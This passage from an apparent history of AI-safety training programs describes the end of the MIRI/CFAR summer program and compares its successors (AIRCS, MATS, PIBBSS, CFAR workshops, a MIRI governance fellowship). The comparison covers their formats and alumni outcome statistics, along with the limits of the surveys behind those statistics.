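Defenders can also point out that other retreats have the same problem. People who run meditation retreats and self-help courses have told Salamon that their programs occasionally trigger manic or psychotic episodes in people prone to them. If so, the cause may be intense introspection in general and have little to do with MIRI or CFAR. That would make the organizers less unusual, but it would also be a reason for any such program to screen applicants carefully and keep the stay short.

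One critic argued that, despite the comparison, even a few cases of psychosis should have made CFAR stop and rethink. Psychosis is a failure to tell what is real, the critic reasoned, and rationality training is supposed to make people better at that. Salamon first replied that she had spent perhaps 200 hours trying to understand the problem. She later agreed that a good rationality course ought to leave people less vulnerable to psychosis.

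Time away from ordinary life may also be the source of both the benefits and the risks. A CFAR staff member has said that workshops work partly because people leave "work mode" behind and have room to question things they had taken for granted. Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen both changed their plans during three weeks away from graduate school. A participant with worse judgment, or worse advice, could have made an equally large change and regretted it. CFAR's later decision to try several shorter workshops instead relied on people still being able to rethink their lives if they went home in between.

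## The end of the program and the formats that followed

The August 2019 program is the last one on record. Neither MIRI nor CFAR seems to have announced that the program was over, and there is no sign that the shorter workshops CFAR had in mind as a replacement took place.

### Why there was no sixth program

Salamon said in December 2019 that CFAR expected to replace the program with repeated shorter workshops as an experiment, partly because she was worried about participants' stability. In its fundraising post that month, MIRI said only that it was considering a shorter format for 2020. Both organizers were moving away from the two-week stay before the pandemic began.

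The pandemic probably explains why the shorter version didn't happen. MIRI had planned ten AIRCS workshops for 2020, but its *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* lists the most recent ones as being in late 2019 and early 2020. MIRI moved most of its operations to more rural areas in March, and 30 people could hardly have shared a house in Bodega Bay that summer. But neither organization has publicly given this reason for dropping the summer program.

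The program probably stayed closed after the pandemic because MIRI needed fewer recruits. At the end of 2019, MIRI expected to add about ten research staff within two years. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project, begun in 2017, was a search for a way to build AI that people could align without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. Some of its staff were leaving.

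MIRI was still working on the mathematics that the fellows had studied, though. It counted Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their surroundings, among its most interesting public work of 2020. It also published a large revision of the account of embedded agency. Even so, a program that supplied new staff was less useful to an institute that was losing researchers and looking for a new plan. This too is an inference, because MIRI did not mention the program in its update.

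Both organizations later moved further from the program's work. MIRI (2024) made public communication and policy its top priority because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. CFAR spent about five years in what it called "hibernation". Salamon wrote that in 2020 she had come to distrust efforts to bring many people's thinking into line, and felt that her work for CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI had involved too much of this.

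MIRI still liked small alignment retreats in 2020 because they seemed to produce unusually many productive conversations, and it hoped to build a workplace that felt like that every day. Researchers who had spent the year living and working together in the countryside reported surprisingly large benefits. This is consistent with Salamon's warning about long workshops, since these researchers had their ordinary work to do.

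### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

AIRCS, which MIRI and CFAR had run since February 2018, was the closest thing to a shorter version of the summer program. In 2019 the organizers described it as lasting five days instead of two weeks and taking place about every two months, with more computer science and less focus on embedded agency. Eight AIRCS workshops actually took place that year.

The workshops were free, and MIRI paid for travel from anywhere in the world. Participants spent mornings and afternoons in talks, classes and discussions, and on walks. Some classes taught CFAR techniques such as double crux and Focusing, and others covered forecasting, disagreements about where the technical problems lie, and possible research directions. Participants had little time for research itself. One, who was applying for a MIRI internship, wrote afterwards that they still didn't know what a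 person could concretely do to help with alignment.

By the end of 2019, MIRI typically found its hires and job-trial candidates through AIRCS, so it no longer depended on the summer program for staff. In August 2019, CFAR reported that eight AIRCS alumni had found new full-time jobs in AI safety, and that roughly half of them said the workshops had played a substantial role.

A rough calculation puts this in proportion. A CFAR organizer later gave figures of about nine workshops a year and 15 participants in each, which would mean about 200 participants in those 18 months. Eight jobs among 200 people is 4 percent, compared with about 20 percent for the 2015 summer program. But AIRCS took much less of each person's time:

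AIRCS: 200 people × 4.5 days / 8 jobs ≈ 110 participant-days per job

2015 summer program: 14 people × 20 days / 3 jobs ≈ 90 participant-days per job

These are close, given how uncertain the attendance figures are. The counts also differ in what they include, since two of the three MIRI researchers were part-time, while CFAR counted only full-time jobs but included other employers. Some AIRCS participants had attended only a few weeks earlier, so they had hardly had time to change jobs.

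### Programs built around a research project

MATS, the largest of the later programs considered here, began in the winter of 2021–22. It pairs each fellow with an established researcher for a single project. The autumn 2026 program lasted ten weeks. According to MATS, the program starting in January 2027 lasts 12 weeks, pays $6,400 a month and gives each fellow a research manager as well as a mentor. Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and more than 80 percent of those who apply are accepted.

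Hubinger and Wentworth, who both posted on the summer program's 2019 writing day, were among the 15 MATS mentors in the summer of 2023, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023).

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) looks for people who study intelligent behavior in other fields, typically with a doctorate or close to one, and matches them with mentors from AI alignment. PIBBSS reported that its 2024 fellowship began with a retreat, continued for three months in a shared London office and ended with a symposium. One fellow, a mathematics professor at the University of Toronto, worked on a theory of how neural networks learn.

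MIRI's own 2026 fellowship has little in common with the Summer Fellows Program. MIRI planned eight weeks of AI governance work, mostly remote, with the first week in Berkeley. Fellows would choose a project from a list or design their own, then spend seven weeks on it with guidance from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. One suggested project was to find out which hardware signals best reveal that someone is training an AI on monitored chips. MIRI said that one of the main goals was to identify people to hire full-time.

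CFAR's new workshops kept the rationality training from the old program. They still teach trigger-action plans, goal factoring and Focusing, along with newer material such as having participants log the times their own reactions surprise them. The workshops normally cost between $2,000 and $5,000 depending on income, whereas the summer program was free.

| Program | Length | Rationality training | Mentoring | Expected output | Purpose |
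|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer program, 2015–2019 | two to three weeks | at least a third of working days in 2016 | MIRI staff as collaborators | early research, and blog posts in the last two years | develop research skills and find MIRI staff |
| AIRCS, 2018–2020 | four to five days | mixed with AI risk; share unknown | conversations with staff | none required | introduce programmers to AI risk and find staff |
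| MATS | 10–12 weeks, with a possible 6–12 months more | one related workshop in 2023, plus coaching | a mentor and a research manager | a research project | train AI safety researchers and founders |
| PIBBSS, 2024 | three months | none reported | a mentor | a research project and a talk | bring researchers from other fields into AI safety |
| CFAR workshops, from 2025 | four and a half days | most of the program | five instructors for about 25 people | none required | improve participants' thinking |
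| MIRI governance fellowship, 2026 | eight weeks | none announced | the governance team | a research project | produce governance research and find staff |

None of the later programs in the table teaches both subjects the way the summer program did. MATS comes closest. One of its nine workshops in 2023 was on "crux decomposition", which sounds related to double crux. Its coaches also helped scholars (its term for fellows) with procrastination and with choosing between research directions, but scholars who used the coaching averaged only 3.4 hours of it over the whole summer.

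Rocket and colleagues reported that scholars estimated they gained an average of 22 productive hours from the coaching. That would be about 7 percent of an eight-week research phase at 40 hours a week, close to Soares's estimate of what CFAR had done for MIRI, though both figures are guesses. Scholars valued the coaching at $3,705 on average, but the median was $750, so a few people seem to have found it far more useful than the rest.

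MATS now tests reasoning before it admits people. Applicants for the 2027 program took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, according to MATS. MIRI's marble puzzle served a similar purpose in 2019, but MIRI also gave the people it admitted several days of classes in reasoning.

### What the longer programs gain and lose

The main gain is time. Twelve weeks of full-time work is 480 hours, at least 16 times as much as three research days. Someone can try an idea, find out it doesn't work and still have two months left.

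Even so, many projects take longer than that to become papers. In MATS's (2026) analysis of a 2025 alumni survey, 56 of 73 respondents from earlier groups (77 percent) had published something since the program, compared with 12 of 33 (36 percent) from the two most recent groups. The difference could partly reflect who replied, but people who finished recently have also had less time to publish. In August 2026 MATS announced a residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers, because it thought some problems need years of sustained work.

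Fellows don't necessarily get more of an expert's time. Rocket and colleagues wrote that mentors often had only one or two hours a week for technical discussion with scholars. Over 12 weeks this would come to 12 to 24 hours, or at most three days of working side by side. But mentors can see how a project develops and respond to each failure, which MIRI's staff could do only for fellows who stayed in touch.

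Longer programs also make it easier to separate help from assessment. MATS mentors help decide which scholars may continue, so scholars have a reason to hide problems from their mentors. MATS therefore kept its coaches and its community manager, who helped with conflicts and mental health, separate from the people who evaluated scholars. Summer program participants who hoped to work at MIRI could also have used help from someone who wasn't evaluating them. A two-week program could have made the same arrangement, but it would have needed extra staff for a small group.

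The longer programs lack the summer program's shared method. The summer program taught everyone the same techniques, so when two fellows disagreed, either could suggest looking for a double crux. MATS tried to give its 2023 scholars a common course in alignment, with four discussion sessions, before the research began. About a quarter attended none, and only about 15 percent attended all four. Many mentors had set their own reading, and some told scholars to give the course low priority. PIBBSS also said that its 2024 group needed more cohesion.

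Fellows may also get less practice finding research questions. About a quarter of the MATS scholars in 2023 had complete control over their research direction, another quarter worked on a project their mentor assigned or offered from a list, and the rest were in between. A good mentor's list can keep a beginner from spending months on a hopeless question. But Hubinger's group in 2018 started from conversations about something that puzzled them, and a fellow with an assigned project has less reason to look for such a puzzle.

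Like the summer program, MATS aims to improve research judgment. It wants scholars to develop "taste", meaning a sense of which assumptions to question and when to drop a line of research. They are now supposed to learn this mainly from a mentor and their own project, which may work better for the research many of them do. About a third of the 2023 projects involved testing or demonstrating what AI models can do, and an experiment can show within days that an idea was wrong. Someone working on logical uncertainty may take much longer to find a mistake, so CFAR's training would have been more useful there, if it worked.

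### What the alumni figures show

The later programs have published much more about their results, though they measured different things.

| Program and date | People covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summer program, 2015 | probably about 14 participants | 3 MIRI researchers within a year, 2 of them part-time |
| AIRCS, to August 2019 | perhaps 200 participants | 8 new full-time jobs in AI safety |
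| PIBBSS, 2024 | 8 mentors | 6 rated the outcome at least 7 out of 10 |
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 alumni (46% of those eligible) | 78% doing alignment research |
| MATS, 2025 survey | 106 alumni analyzed, of 123 who replied | 64% had published since the program |
| MATS, August 2026 | alumni who finished before 2026; sample size not stated | 75% working in AI safety or security |

MATS had 631 alumni when it gave the 75 percent figure, the most recent one, but it did not state how many of them the figure covered or how it found out where they worked. A few months earlier, when it had 446 fellows, MATS had put the share at about 80 percent. The drop could mean that more alumni had left the field or that MATS had counted differently.

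The response rate MATS published for the 2024 survey shows how much missing answers can matter. If the 72 respondents were 46 percent of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in all. Of the respondents, 56 were doing alignment research. Depending on how many of the other 85 alumni were too, the true share was between 36 percent (56/157) and 90 percent (141/157). It was probably closer to the reported 78 percent than to 36 percent, but people who have left a field are less likely to answer a survey about their careers in it.

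The 2025 survey has the same weakness. According to the analysis, the sample leans heavily toward successful alumni who are still involved with MATS, and the results are an upper limit on the program's effect. The analysis is also inconsistent. Its table implies that about 95 percent of the 106 people worked at AI safety organizations, but its written summary gives "50–80%+". According to the summary, alumni also credited connections and credentials more often than skills, but "increased research/technical skill" tops the analysis's own list with 32 mentions, ahead of a stronger résumé with 30.

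The 20 percent figure for the 2015 summer program isn't directly comparable with the 75 percent for MATS, because it covers only people who joined MIRI, a single small employer, within a year. It excludes Bruylant, who went to Arbital, and would exclude anyone who did alignment research at a university. There were also far fewer jobs in 2015, when only a handful of people worked full-time on alignment. By 2023 MATS could hold a career fair with 12 organizations and independent researchers.

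MATS also chooses from many more applicants. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 program and about 120 received offers, or 5 percent. Many of its fellows were already on their way into the field. MATS asked its 2023 scholars what they might have done that summer instead, and let them choose several answers. Half chose independent research and 46 percent chose studying on their own. One respondent to the 2024 survey said MATS had sped up their outcome by more than six months, which is similar to Garrabrant's most likely estimate for the MIRI program.

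Participants' ratings don't help much either. MATS fellows recently rated their program 9.4 out of 10 on average, and participants in CFAR's July 2019 mainline workshop gave an average of 9.6 when asked whether they were glad they had come. A four-day workshop and a 12-week research program are very unlikely to have affected people's careers equally, so high ratings mostly show that people enjoyed themselves or felt their time was well spent.

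An outside attempt to follow alumni had similar problems. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS and PIBBSS, and found that around 80 percent of the alumni still worked in AI safety. Clay had no formal definition of such work and called the result directional. People who list a fellowship on LinkedIn may also be more likely to have stayed in the field. More than a fifth of the alumni had done at least one other fellowship, so several programs could count the same person as a success.
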